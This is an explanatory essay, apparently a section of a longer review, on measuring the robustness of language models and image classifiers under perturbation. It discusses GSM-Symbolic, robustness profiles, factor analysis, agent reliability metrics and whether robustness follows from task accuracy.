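| Two-digit addition after 16 worked examples | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |

GPT-4 could count in these bases much better than it could add in them. It was also more accurate in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10 but less common. A general procedure for addition would not work better in familiar bases, so this pattern is better evidence of recall than the drop in accuracy alone.

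Still, 39% in base 9 is far above chance, and 16 worked examples raised it to 88%. Wu and colleagues also found that models that did well under the usual rules mostly did well under the unusual ones. They concluded that reasoning and reciting are "not a dichotomy" and can coexist in one model, which a yes-or-no test cannot show.

The argument reached its widest audience with *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), which turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with slots for names and numbers. The researchers filled each template in 50 ways to make 50 versions of the same test, then ran 25 models on them. A model's score could differ between versions by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Most models did better on the original questions than on the new versions, which suggested that the originals may have leaked into their training data. Changing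 the names lowered scores less than changing the numbers.

Their most dramatic test, GSM-NoOp, added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't change the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. The table gives accuracy in percent for five of the models.

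| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Added clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 18.6 |

Phi-3-mini's score fell the most, by more than 65 points. Giving models eight solved versions of the same question, without the extra clause, barely helped some of them, though it helped certain weaker ones a good deal. Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a new goal. They hypothesised that current models could not do this and instead replicated steps from their training data.

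### The practical case for a verdict

Whatever the argument proves about reasoning, a yes-or-no verdict is useful for deciding whether to deploy a system. A hospital considering a dosage assistant can't rely on an average accuracy of 98% if the failures all come from one common way of phrasing a request. Rare phrasings also matter when a system has many users. At a million questions a day, a wording that appears once in ten thousand questions will appear a hundred times a day. Someone who has to guarantee the system's behaviour needs a claim about all variants, which an average can't provide.

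Štefánik and colleagues give a similar reason for the yes-or-no labels in their competition. A laboratory or a tutoring company may have to choose among several models with similar benchmark scores, and some of them may fail when a problem is reformulated. Entrants therefore label each combination of a problem, a model and a kind of change as robust or not.

Testing can't guarantee that a model will pass every variation. If a model passes all of n randomly chosen variants, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. So 3,000 clean passes support a claim of at most one failure in a thousand, and only for variants from the same source. A yes-or-no decision can also be based on a property that comes in degrees. A bank approves or refuses a loan based on a credit score, and another bank may use a different cut-off.

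Whether a model counts as robust can depend on the cut-off. Štefánik and colleagues describe a robust model as one that stays correct under all perturbations of a given kind, but their formula classifies a model as non-robust only if it fails on a majority of them. A model that fails four variants in ten therefore counts as robust under the formula, even though it does not fit their description.

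The choice of variants matters just as much. In the earlier invented example, model A scored 80% under all three perturbations, while model B scored 90% on rephrased and misspelt problems but 60% with distractors. A tester who requires 75% under every perturbation would pass A and fail B, but one who requires 85% and leaves out distractors would do the opposite. Requiring a model to solve every variant removes the need for a cut-off, but then almost every model fails, so the result doesn't help in choosing between them.

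### Slips, distractions and misreadings

Line 3 of the argument does not allow for slips, but a student who understands the bakery problem may still write 8 × 6 = 46. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a post on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR, makes this objection to GSM-Symbolic. Solving a word problem means turning the text into operations and then carrying them out, and the post counts only the first step as reasoning.

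The new numbers were larger than the originals in the template that Mirzadeh and colleagues printed as their example. The ICLR post uses measured error rates for addition to estimate that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums right 82.1% of the time with those numbers and 86.6% with smaller ones. That 4.5-point gap is close to the model's actual drop of 5.9 points on the benchmark. One template is weak evidence about the other 99, but Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, confirmed that the new numbers are larger across the set, and found a statistically significant change in only 8 of 20 open models.

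The original scores are uncertain too. Phi-3.5-mini scored 88% on 100 questions, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 80% to 93%, which includes its 82.1% score on the new versions. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under the post's assumptions, but they reject those assumptions.

They reply that arithmetic errors explain little of the decline. They extracted the equations from Gemma2-9b-it's solutions and found 98.9% of them correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. If a solution takes four calculations and errors are independent, the difference between those rates accounts for about 2 of the 8 points the model lost.

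They also point to the versions in which only the names change. They argue that a true reasoner should always solve the renamed question if it solved the original, and never if it didn't. Gemma2-9b's results don't fit that pattern, even with the model's randomness turned off. They grant that people vary too, but believe, without offering any measurements, that this variation is extremely small on such simple problems, especially when people can write down their working.

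Irrelevant information commonly distracts people. In the flanker task, a standard test of attention, people respond to a central symbol surrounded by others. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* that people become slower and less accurate as the number of distractors grows. Shi and colleagues cite studies in which irrelevant information misled children and adults. Psychologists have also found that irrelevant text in an arithmetic story can affect performance when it introduces an interfering number, and that the wording of that text has an effect.

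So a reasoner can violate line 3. We don't know how often people would do so on these tests, because none of the three experiments had people solve the same perturbed problems. We therefore can't tell whether o1-preview's fall of nearly 19 points is worse than a distracted student's. A comparison would have to account for time limits, since Wu and colleagues suspect that people would also do worse under unfamiliar rules if they were rushed, though not necessarily if they had time to revise. They borrow a distinction from linguistics between competence, what someone is able to do, and performance, what they do on a given occasion. The conclusion in line 5 is about competence, but a perturbation test measures performance.

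Wrong answers can help to separate slips from systematic failures. Slips produce scattered errors, and asking again often removes them. But two unrelated models made the same mistake on the kiwi problem, and the answer of 185 shows that it came from subtracting the small kiwis. In another problem, a shopper pays for erasers, notebooks and paper, and the question mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. The bill is $291, but o1-preview took off the 10% and answered $261.90. Errors like these support line 5 much better than a difference in scores does, because they show the models using the extra clause in their calculations.

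Even so, these results have more than one possible explanation. The model may turn any number near a familiar cue into an operation, which would be a failure to reason from the problem's structure. Or it may assume that the small kiwis were mentioned for a reason, in which case it misunderstood the question but reasoned correctly from that misunderstanding. The second explanation is less plausible for the shopping bill, because the question there is what the shopper should pay now.

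### What a pass would prove

Even if the five-line argument shows that a model that fails is not reasoning, it does not show that a model that passes is. Each GSM-Symbolic template comes with a formula that turns its numbers into the answer. A program that stored all 100 formulas and recognised which template it was facing would solve all 5,000 questions, but it could not solve a question from a new template. A perfect score therefore shows only that a method is general over the variation the tester included. The MATH-Perturb benchmark, for example, includes changes that make the original method fail, so a model that had only memorised that method would get those questions wrong. Wu and colleagues add that even unusual conditions, such as rotated drawings, may well have appeared in the training data, so success under them can overstate a model's ability.

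Defenders can accept all this and still hold that every real reasoner passes the test, while conceding that some systems that don't reason pass too. But a pass then means only that the tester has not yet found a failure. It no longer guarantees that the system reasons, and that guarantee was what made a yes-or-no verdict attractive.

### From 2024 to 2026

Even in the 2024 results, the strongest models handled some changes that sharply lowered the other models' scores. When Mirzadeh and colleagues made each question harder by adding two further conditions, Gemma2-9b-it fell to 41.8%, while o1-preview stayed at 94.0%. The added clause still lowered o1-preview's score.

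*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reports a rerun of that test on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its original added-clause questions, so the rerun used newly generated ones, and accuracy dropped again. GPT-5.5 then removed every question whose added clause a reasonable solver might take into account. On the 117 of 945 questions that remained, accuracy fell by only 0 to 2 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

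GPT-4o lost 32 points in 2024, and the rerun used a version from that time. For this model, at least, the change is therefore due to the choice of clauses rather than to progress in the model. The screening has a weakness, because the model doing it may discard exactly the clauses that models tend to misjudge. But when a second model did the screening, it kept three times as many questions, and the drops were still indistinguishable from zero.

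Meanwhile, AI systems were doing things that the 2024 conclusion seemed to rule out. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) contrasts Apple's later criticism of AI reasoning as an "illusion" with gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and with an OpenAI model solving a famous research problem in one attempt in May 2026.

Solving an open problem counts as reasoning by the definition Mirzadeh and colleagues use, because it means taking logical steps towards a goal that nobody had reached before, with no solution in the training text to copy. Whether or not Gemma2-9b was reasoning, the general claim that language models cannot reason is false of current systems.

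That success is much weaker evidence about brittleness on easy problems. Mathematicians can check a solution to a research problem before anyone relies on it, but a homework assistant usually gives one unchecked answer. One success and one failure by the same system are enough to refute both the claim that it can't reason and the claim that it always will. Štefánik and colleagues report that variants of competition problems could still systematically mislead GPT 5.2 and Gemini-Pro. Newer models have since replaced GPT 5.2, but solving a research problem doesn't show how often a model would make an error like adding the loaves of bread to the muffins.

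## The view that robustness is several properties

Some researchers argue that no single number can predict how a model will perform under every kind of change, so testers have to report a robustness profile, with a separate score for each kind. They reject both a verdict of "robust" and an average over harmless changes, because both treat all such changes alike.

### What the claim rules out

If robustness were a single property, a more robust model would do at least as well as a less robust one under every kind of perturbation. Some kinds could still do more harm than others. Distractors might lower every model's score by 20 points and typing errors by only 2, but the models would stay in the same order. The order of the invented models A and B changes, since A does better with distractors and B does better with typing errors. If the rankings of real models change like this more often than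 chance would explain, a single number cannot describe their robustness.

The strong form of the claim is that the kinds of robustness are independent, so a model's score with typing errors doesn't help predict its score with distractors. The weak form is that the scores are related, but not closely enough for one to replace the others.

How close is close enough depends on what the score is for, but a formula gives a feel for it. Suppose that two robustness scores follow a joint bell curve across models, with a correlation of r. For two models picked at random, the chance that the one with the better first score also has the better second score is

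> 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The chance of putting a pair of models in the right order is 50% when r = 0, 67% when r = 0.5, and 86% when r = 0.9. So even a correlation of 0.9, which most researchers would call very high, puts about one pair in seven in the wrong order. Finding that robustness scores are correlated therefore refutes the strong form of the view but not the weak one.

### Origins in image recognition

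The idea comes from research on image classifiers, where some researchers had begun to use "robustness" to mean only resistance to attack. In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) asked whether such resistance carries over to ordinary damage, such as blur, poor lighting or a shifted camera. They trained the same small network, ResNet-18, in several ways to recognise birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish. One version trained on images with ten kinds of ordinary damage, and four others on images altered by an attack. They scored robustness by the retention ratio.

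Training on ordinary damage raised the average ratio over the ten kinds of ordinary damage from 0.85 to 0.97, but the ratio against a simple attack by someone who knows the network's weights stayed at 0.02. Training against attacks raised the ratio for that attack to between 0.41 and 0.62 and left the average for ordinary damage at 0.84 or 0.85. Laugros and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of robustness are "independent attributes".

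The separate scores tell a different story. These are the ratios for the standard network and for one of the attack-trained versions:

| Training | Noise | Blur | Lower contrast | Shifted position | Mean of all ten kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Against attacks | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Training against attacks made the network much better at handling noise and blur but worse at handling low contrast and shifted positions. These gains and losses cancelled out in the mean. The evidence offered for the strong form of the claim, that resistance to attack is independent of resistance to ordinary damage, therefore contradicts it. But the result strengthens the case for reporting a profile of scores, because the mean alone would suggest that the training had no effect.

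*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) compared four ways of making image classifiers more robust: using larger networks, adding self-attention (a component that helps a network relate distant parts of an image), pretraining on about ten times as many labelled images, and training on varied distortions of the training images. It tested them on several kinds of shift, meaning differences between the images a network was trained on and those it is later given. Some of the test images were artistic renditions, such as cartoons, embroidery and origami. Others came from older benchmarks of artificially corrupted images and of photographs chosen because ResNet-50, the standard network in the study, misclassified them.

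| Network | Ordinary photographs | Renditions | Hard photographs | Corruption score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.1% | 36.1% | 2.2% | 76.7 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on more images | 93.0% | 37.2% | 11.4% | 65.8 |
| ResNet-50, trained on distortions | 92.0% | 46.8% | 3.9% | 53.6 |
| ResNet-152, a larger network | 93.2% | 41.3% | 6.1% | 69.3 |

The first three columns of figures give accuracy. The corruption score compares a network's errors with those of AlexNet, an older network that scores 100.

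The second and third rows contrast most sharply. Pretraining multiplied accuracy on the hard photographs by five but barely helped with renditions, while training on distortions added almost 11 points on renditions and under 2 on the hard photographs. But the hard photographs are ones that ResNet-50 fails on, so a method may gain there just by making a network's mistakes different from ResNet-50's usual ones. Another reversal in the table avoids this problem. The pretrained network handles corruptions better than the larger network, but the larger network beats it on renditions by 4 points. With 30,000 renditions in the test, that gap is far larger than the choice of images could produce by chance.

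No method helped on every shift. Error rates roughly doubled when networks trained on shopfronts in the United States, Mexico and Canada classified shopfronts in France. ResNet-50's error rate rose from 27.2% to 56.7%, and the best distortion method lowered that only to 55.4%.

In his thesis, *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks*, co-author Basart (2021) calls this conclusion the "multivariate" hypothesis, that no single property of a model wholly governs how robust it is to natural shifts. He uses it to explain why earlier papers had contradicted each other. Each had treated one benchmark as the measure of robustness, and a method that helped on one benchmark could fail on another. He contrasts this with ordinary accuracy, which a single figure can reasonably summarize because networks that do better on ImageNet, the field's main benchmark, reliably do better on other recognition tasks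 after further training. This is the weak form of the claim, since Basart accepts that ordinary accuracy strongly predicts accuracy under a shift and denies only that it fully determines it.

Most of this evidence concerns the effects of changing how a network is trained. How existing models differ from one another is a separate question, and it can have a different answer. A training method could improve one kind of robustness alone even if all the kinds rise and fall together across the models people use. Similarly, a diet lowers people's weight without changing their height, even though tall people tend to weigh more than short people.

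### Looking for hidden factors

One way to study how scores rise and fall together is factor analysis. Imagine a school with marks for 500 pupils in ten subjects. Pupils who do well in physics tend to do well in chemistry, and pupils who do well in French tend to do well in German. Factor analysis looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that would account for these patterns. It approximates each subject's marks as a weighted sum:

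> mark ≈ λ₁ × factor 1 + λ₂ × factor 2 + …

The weights λ, called loadings, run from −1 to 1 once all the marks are on a common scale. If physics has a loading of 0.8 on factor 1 and 0.1 on factor 2, and the factors are uncorrelated, then factor 1 accounts for 0.64 of the variance in physics marks and factor 2 for 0.01. If all the sciences have high loadings on factor 1, an analyst might name it "scientific ability", but that name is an interpretation because the method produces only the numbers.

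The analyst also decides how many factors to keep. A common rule is to keep every factor that accounts for at least as much variance as one original column of marks. Under this rule, finding a single factor doesn't show that the scores are closely related. If two scores have a correlation of only 0.1, their shared factor accounts for 1.1 columns' worth of variance and the remainder for 0.9, so the analyst keeps one factor. Yet by the earlier formula, if one model beats another on the first score, it would also do so on the second only 53% of the time.

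Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, applied the method to image classifiers. They produced more than 31,000 networks by fine-tuning nine types of pretrained network, which means training them further on a particular task. They tested the resulting networks on 172 pairs of datasets. In each pair, a network trained on the first dataset had to recognise the same classes of object in the second under different conditions, such as in sketches instead of photographs.

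The factor analysis covered at most 7,776 of the networks, those that had trained on a full dataset and not on a small sample of it. Each had 16 scores, and Wenzel and colleagues kept four factors, which they set to be uncorrelated:

| Factor | Scores with substantial loadings |
|---|---|
| 1 | Error on ordinary, corrupted and attacked images, and also error under natural shifts |
| 2 | Almost all the scores under natural shifts, and no others |
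| 3 | Calibration, or how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy |
| 4 | Disparity in a network's predictions between groups of images |

The first factor gives some support to measuring robustness with a single number. It covers three conditions that researchers had studied separately, and it also appears in the errors under natural shifts. Among scores measured on the original kind of data, ordinary error best predicted error under a natural shift. Corruption tests added almost nothing to that prediction. Their average rank correlation with error under natural shifts was 0.44, close to the 0.49 for ordinary error, but it fell to 0.01 once Wenzel and colleagues subtracted what ordinary error already predicted. They also found no dataset pair on which networks with better ordinary accuracy systematically did worse after the shift.

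Defenders of profiles can point to the second factor and to the size of the 0.49 correlation, which means that roughly two in three pairs of networks are in the right order. The average also hides large differences between dataset pairs. On some, accuracy after the shift rose steadily with ordinary accuracy. On others, networks with nearly identical ordinary accuracy differed widely after the shift, or the two accuracies had no visible relation. Accuracy on another naturally shifted dataset predicted accuracy after the shift better than ordinary accuracy did, which suggests that coping with natural shifts is partly a separate skill.

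The design of the analysis limits what either side can conclude from it. Wenzel and colleagues applied 17 types of corruption but entered only one corrupted version of each score, so the analysis could not have found separate factors for, say, blur and noise. It also pooled networks trained on 36 datasets. A difficult dataset raises every kind of error, which inflates the first factor. Within datasets, though, ordinary and corrupted error still had an average correlation of 0.68. The method also forced the factors to be uncorrelated, so finding a second factor is no evidence for the strong form of the claim.

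These results seem to contradict those of Laugros and colleagues, who found that training networks to handle ordinary damage did nothing against attacks. Two differences in method probably explain the conflict. Wenzel and colleagues varied the type of network, the learning rate, the length of training and the distortions applied to training images, but did not train against attacks, so none of their networks had the specialised resistance that Laugros and colleagues created. Wenzel and colleagues also analysed plain error, whereas Laugros and colleagues divided by baseline accuracy. A network that is better at recognising dogs makes fewer errors on clean, blurred and attacked images of dogs, so a factor drawn from plain error may mostly reflect competence at the task. Only tests on language models can show whether they follow a similar pattern.

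### The argument from safety engineering

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University reach a similar position after surveying how engineers assess aircraft, nuclear plants, cars and industrial processes. They found that none of these fields relies on an average success rate. Aviation standards, for example, require tests of hardware against extreme temperatures, vibration, lightning and electromagnetic interference. A part that survives heat may still crack under vibration, and a good average over the two tests could hide that weakness. From this survey they derive four dimensions of reliability for AI agents: consistency between runs, robustness, predictability (whether an agent can tell when it is likely to fail) and safety.

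The analogy supports testing each kind of change separately until there is reason not to, but it does not show that robustness to each kind is a separate property in AI models. Engineers know the physical reasons why heat and vibration damage a part differently, and they can specify the conditions in which an aircraft will fly. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet list the conditions an AI agent will meet.

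Their robustness score combines the three retention ratios described earlier, for tool faults, changed environments and reworded instructions. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. The 165 tasks from GAIA require skills such as web browsing, reading files and running code. They also used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, which simulates customer service, and excluded the other 24 because other researchers had found errors in them.

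Most models scored close to the maximum under faults and changed environments. Scores for reworded instructions differed widely between models, with modest improvement among the newest. Rabanser and colleagues find this counterintuitive, since agents that cope with real technical failures should also cope with casually worded requests.

The tests were mild, which may explain part of the pattern. According to the published procedure, each tool call had a 20% chance of a fault such as a timeout or a server error, but the fault could clear on any of three retries, with chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 10.5%, so only about 2% of calls ended in a lasting fault. In a task with 20 calls, an agent would have about a one in three chance of meeting a lasting fault. The pseudocode also places the retries in the testing software, so the agent need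 not have done anything clever to recover. High scores on this test show that agents tolerate rare faults, but are little evidence of how they would cope with a tool that keeps failing, such as a booking system that repeatedly goes down.

The rewordings were harsher. GPT-4o wrote five versions of each task in the style of a hurried user, with abbreviations, missing words and typing errors. One example turns a full question about the population of France's capital into "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower? (most recent census)". The resulting score combines at least two kinds of change, rephrasing and typing errors. The filter that Rabanser and colleagues describe removes formatting debris and very short texts, so a version missing a necessary detail could have stayed in the test. That would lower the scores, but since every model received the same versions, it is less likely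 to explain why some models lost so much more than others.

Nearly all the models did well on two of the three tests, so the study can't show whether a model that resists faults also resists rewording. That would require models whose scores differ on both. The results do show how much averaging can shrink a difference between models. If two agents both score 1.0 for faults and for the environment, but 0.9 and 0.7 for rewording, their averages are 0.97 and 0.90, so a gap of 0.2 in rewording becomes a gap of 0.07.

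### Why safety stays out of the average

Rabanser and colleagues do average consistency, predictability and robustness into an overall score, but they leave safety out. Their safety score is

> safety = 1 − (probability of a violation) × (average severity of violations)

where a violation means breaking a rule such as "verify the customer's identity" and the most severe violations count as 1. An agent that behaves perfectly on 99% of tasks and causes a catastrophe on the other 1% scores 1 − 0.01 × 1, or 0.99. Averaged with three other scores of 0.8, that would raise the agent's overall mark. Rabanser and colleagues call safety violations a "tail phenomenon", meaning that the harm lies in rare extreme cases, which an average is bound to play down. They therefore treat safety as a hard constraint, so that good results elsewhere cannot make up for a decline in it.

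Similarly, if an agent handles nine kinds of change and breaks on the tenth, its average robustness score still looks good, but a user who depends on the tenth gets no benefit from the other nine. Reporting safety separately doesn't fully solve the problem, because a safety score of 0.99 looks reassuring even on its own. A user would also want to know how often severe violations occur.

### Objections to profiles

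Critics can object that the categories are arbitrary. Every typing error differs slightly from every other, so a profile could have thirty entries instead of three. The boundaries are also unclear, even in careful work. In GAIA, the "environment" changes of Rabanser and colleagues alter the question as well as the tools. They add "please" and "thank you", put "Paris" in lower case and write out the date. These are changes of wording, but they are scored separately from the rewordings. Rabanser and colleagues concede that their choice of metrics is subjective.

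Laugros and colleagues offer a partial answer by using experiments to decide which categories to merge. They started with 17 kinds of damage and dropped two that hardly affected the network. Networks trained on any one of three kinds of noise became robust to the other two, with retention ratios of at least 0.96. Four kinds of blur behaved similarly, with ratios of at least 0.89. They kept one kind of noise and one kind of blur, which left ten categories. The procedure can show that two categories are really one, so the number of categories is not just a matter of taste. But it requires retraining a network for every kind of change, and outsiders cannot do that with a commercial language model. Outsiders can only check whether scores rise and fall together across the available models, and a new model may not fit the pattern.

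Profiles are also noisy. If a tester has 400 answers and an accuracy near 80%, the overall figure has a standard error of 2 points. If those answers are split evenly among four kinds of change, each entry has a standard error of 4 points. On τ-bench, which has 26 tasks, a single task changes accuracy by almost 4 points. Testing more problems for each kind of change would reduce the noise, which costs money but is otherwise straightforward. If the weak form of the claim is right, the tester can also move a noisy score part of the way towards the value predicted from the other entries. This would not help under the strong form, because the other entries would have no predictive value.

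Ranking is harder to preserve, since one model clearly beats another only if it is at least as good on every entry. If the strong form were true and the entries were unrelated, each of two models would have an even chance of leading on any given entry, and the probability that one of them led on all k would be 2 × (1/2)ᵏ. That would be one pair in four with three entries and one in 512 with ten, so a league table would be impossible. Clear wins are more common when scores are related. Defenders of profiles can reply that if two models have different weaknesses, a ranking that hides this is worse than no ranking. And if one model usually wins on everything, testers will see that in the profiles and can justify going back to a single number.

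### Turning a profile into a decision

A profile can still help users choose a model or decide whether to deploy one if they set a separate minimum for each kind of change. Rabanser and colleagues similarly suggest, for reliability as a whole, that an agent should have to reach minimum scores before it moves from a trial to real use, much as an aircraft system must pass certification.

Suppose a bakery's wholesaler uses a model to add up 1,000 emailed orders a day, and a clerk looks over the totals. The clerk can correct up to a quarter of the rephrased and misspelt orders, so the minimum for each is 75%. The wholesaler tolerates fewer errors caused by distractors, which are harder to spot because a total of 60 muffins looks as plausible as 53. It accepts errors in at most 30 of the 100 orders a day that mention something irrelevant, so the third minimum is 70%.

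The ten problems used earlier for models A and B are far too few for this decision, so suppose a larger test, with 400 problems for each kind of change, gives the same accuracies. To allow for chance, the wholesaler compares each minimum with a lower bound on the model's true accuracy. The bound is set so that a model whose true accuracy was below it would score this well less than about 5% of the time.

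| Kind of change | Orders per day | Minimum | Model A (lower end) | Model B (lower end) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased | 600 | 75% | 80% (76.7%) | 90% (87.5%) |
| Typing errors | 300 | 75% | 80% (76.7%) | 90% (87.5%) |
| Distractor | 100 | 70% | 80% (76.7%) | 60% (56.0%) |

Model A passes and model B fails, but B would make fewer mistakes overall, about 130 a day compared with 200 for A. Rejecting B makes sense only if errors caused by distractors are much more expensive than other errors. If each costs c times as much, A's daily cost is 180 + 20c and B's is 90 + 40c, so A is cheaper when c is above 4.5. A wholesaler who can estimate c should compare the costs directly and doesn't need the minimums. The result is a single number for each model, but it applies only to one user's mix of orders and costs, and calculating it requires the profile. Fixed minimums are more useful where no amount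 of convenience makes up for a failure, as with a wrong dose of medicine.

Testing more kinds of change makes a model that deserves to pass more likely to fail by bad luck. If it has a 95% chance of passing the test for each kind, it has only about a 60% chance of passing all of ten independent tests. The wholesaler can compensate by making the tests larger or by merging kinds that evidence shows to be the same.

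The minimums should also depend on whether anyone checks the work. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant to someone who reviews its output but unacceptable if it acts alone. If the wholesaler dismissed the clerk, model A's 200 wrong totals a day would go straight to the customers.

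## The view that robustness follows from competence at the task

Some researchers think that a model's accuracy on a task largely predicts how consistent its answers are. They argue that a model that has mastered a task gives the same answer however people phrase the question, and that inconsistent answers usually mean the task is hard for the model. If accuracy does predict consistency, robustness profiles would be hard to justify, because they take more work to produce than an accuracy figure: every kind of change needs its own tests.

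Five researchers at IBM, MIT and the Weizmann Institute made this case in February 2026 in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*. They object that earlier studies mostly tested robustness on tasks that were still difficult for models, and treated the resulting brittleness as a trait of the models. Someone shaky at multiplication may solve the bakery problem in one wording and lose track in another, while someone who finds multiplication trivial will answer 53 every time. If robustness depends on how difficult the task is for the model, the same model can be brittle on graduate-level physics and steady on film reviews.

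### The evidence for the view

The IBM-led team tested nine open-weight models on 100 problems from each of six datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Average accuracy | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Decide whether a film review is positive or negative | 97% | 95–97% |
| BoolQ | Answer a yes-or-no question about a passage | 92% | 88–94% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 76% | 70–84% |
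| RewardBench | Pick the better of two replies | 73% | 67–78% |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of MMLU | 61% | 50–80% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 45% | 34–68% |

Each problem came in 24 variants, which combined two wordings of the prompt, two or four worked examples, three noise conditions and two settings for the randomness of the model's output. The noise conditions were no noise, spaces replaced by another character such as a tab, and random strings of 70 characters at both ends of the prompt. The team measured all-variants consistency, which requires a model to give the same answer to all 24 variants, even if that answer is wrong.

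Nine models tested on six datasets gave 54 pairs of accuracy and consistency scores. In a linear fit, consistency rose by 1.05 points for each extra point of accuracy, and accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency.

The team also reanalysed ToRR, a benchmark of reasoning about tables that all five had helped to build. In *The Mighty ToRR*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models about 100 problems from each of ten datasets, with every table laid out in 35 ways. The layouts used seven formats, such as JSON and HTML, each with the table unaltered or rearranged in one of four ways, such as by shuffling its rows. They defined a model's robustness as 1 minus the gap between its best and worst scores on a problem across the 35 layouts, averaged over all problems. Across the 14 models, overall robustness and overall performance correlated at 0.91.

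Finally, the team ran an analysis of variance, which estimates how much of the variation in results comes from each factor. The choice of wording, examples, noise or randomness made little difference to accuracy. About 70% of the effects were not statistically significant, and the largest accounted for 0.5% of the variation. The team concluded that perturbations act like interchangeable sources of noise, which affect a model's answer only when its confidence is low.

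People who hold this view conclude that researchers can put less effort into measuring robustness separately, because it will improve as models master more tasks. They also conclude that people deploying a model can take very high accuracy as a sign that it will answer consistently, at least on older tasks that are now easy for models.

### How much of the link is arithmetic

To show that high accuracy alone would not produce such consistency, the team calculated a chance baseline. If a model has a 96% chance of answering each variant correctly, and the 24 answers are independent, it gets all of them right with probability

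> 0.96²⁴ ≈ 0.375

On IMDB this baseline ranged from 33% to 54%, depending on the model's accuracy, while the observed consistency was between 81% and 94%.

The calculation assumes that all problems are equally hard. Suppose instead that 90 of every 100 reviews are clear enough that the model always classifies them correctly, and that on the other ten it has a 60% chance of being right each time. Its accuracy is still 96%, but it gets all 24 variants right on about 90% of the reviews. This model easily beats the baseline, though its answers on the ten unclear reviews would vary just as much if it read the same wording 24 times.

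Beating the baseline therefore shows that a model's mistakes cluster on certain problems. This fits the team's view that easy problems stay easy, but it doesn't show how much the wording matters on the remaining problems. Measuring that would have required repeating identical prompts and comparing consistency across the repeats with consistency across the 24 variants, none of which was an exact repeat.

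The correlation has the same weakness. A dataset on which a model scores 60% probably contains many problems at the edge of its ability, where its answers would vary from run to run even with identical wording. Consistency would then rise with accuracy even if changes in wording had no effect.

Near the top of the scale, high accuracy also guarantees some consistency. A problem fails to be right on all 24 variants only if it contains at least one mistake, so the share of such problems is largest when every mistake falls on a different problem. This gives

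> share of problems right on all 24 variants ≥ 1 − 24 × (1 − accuracy)

At 99% accuracy, at least 76% of problems must be right on every variant. At 96% accuracy, that minimum falls to 4%, and below about 95.8% it is zero. A model with 76% accuracy on MMLU could be perfectly consistent, always missing the same 24 questions in a hundred, or it could get every question right on some variants and wrong on others. The steady rise the team found across the middle of the range is therefore a real finding about these models, even if it has more than one explanation.

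These calculations and the team's regression both use accuracy averaged over all 24 variants. The regression therefore shows only that accuracy under perturbation predicts consistency under perturbation. Ordinary benchmark accuracy would probably be almost the same as this average because the changes are so mild, but if they were harsher, a tester would have to run the perturbation test to learn the average.

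### Easier tasks or better models

A user choosing a model for one job needs to know whether the more accurate model is also more consistent on that job. The regression provides little evidence about this, because differences between datasets account for about 87% of the variance in accuracy across the 54 pairs, calculated from the team's published accuracies. The 92.4% figure mainly reflects models being more consistent on film reviews than on graduate-level science.

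Models with similar accuracy on one dataset can differ widely in consistency. The team itself points to two open-weight models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Their accuracies on BoolQ are a point apart, at about 94%, but the larger model is consistent on 78% of questions and the smaller on 56%. With 100 questions, a gap of 22 points is unlikely to be due to chance. Each model made roughly 140 mistakes in 2,400 answers, but the smaller model's were spread over at least 44 questions, while the larger model's were concentrated on fewer.

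A more accurate model can be less consistent. On BoolQ, Llama 4 Scout was 6 points less accurate than gpt-oss-20b but about 19 points more consistent. Its accuracy was 88%, and its consistency was about 75%, which is 70.4 points above its chance baseline.

ToRR's correlation of 0.91 does compare models with one another, but only after averaging over ten datasets. On single datasets the link can be much stronger or absent. WikiTQ asks questions about Wikipedia tables, and FinQA requires calculations from financial reports:

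| Model | WikiTQ performance | WikiTQ robustness | FinQA performance | FinQA robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
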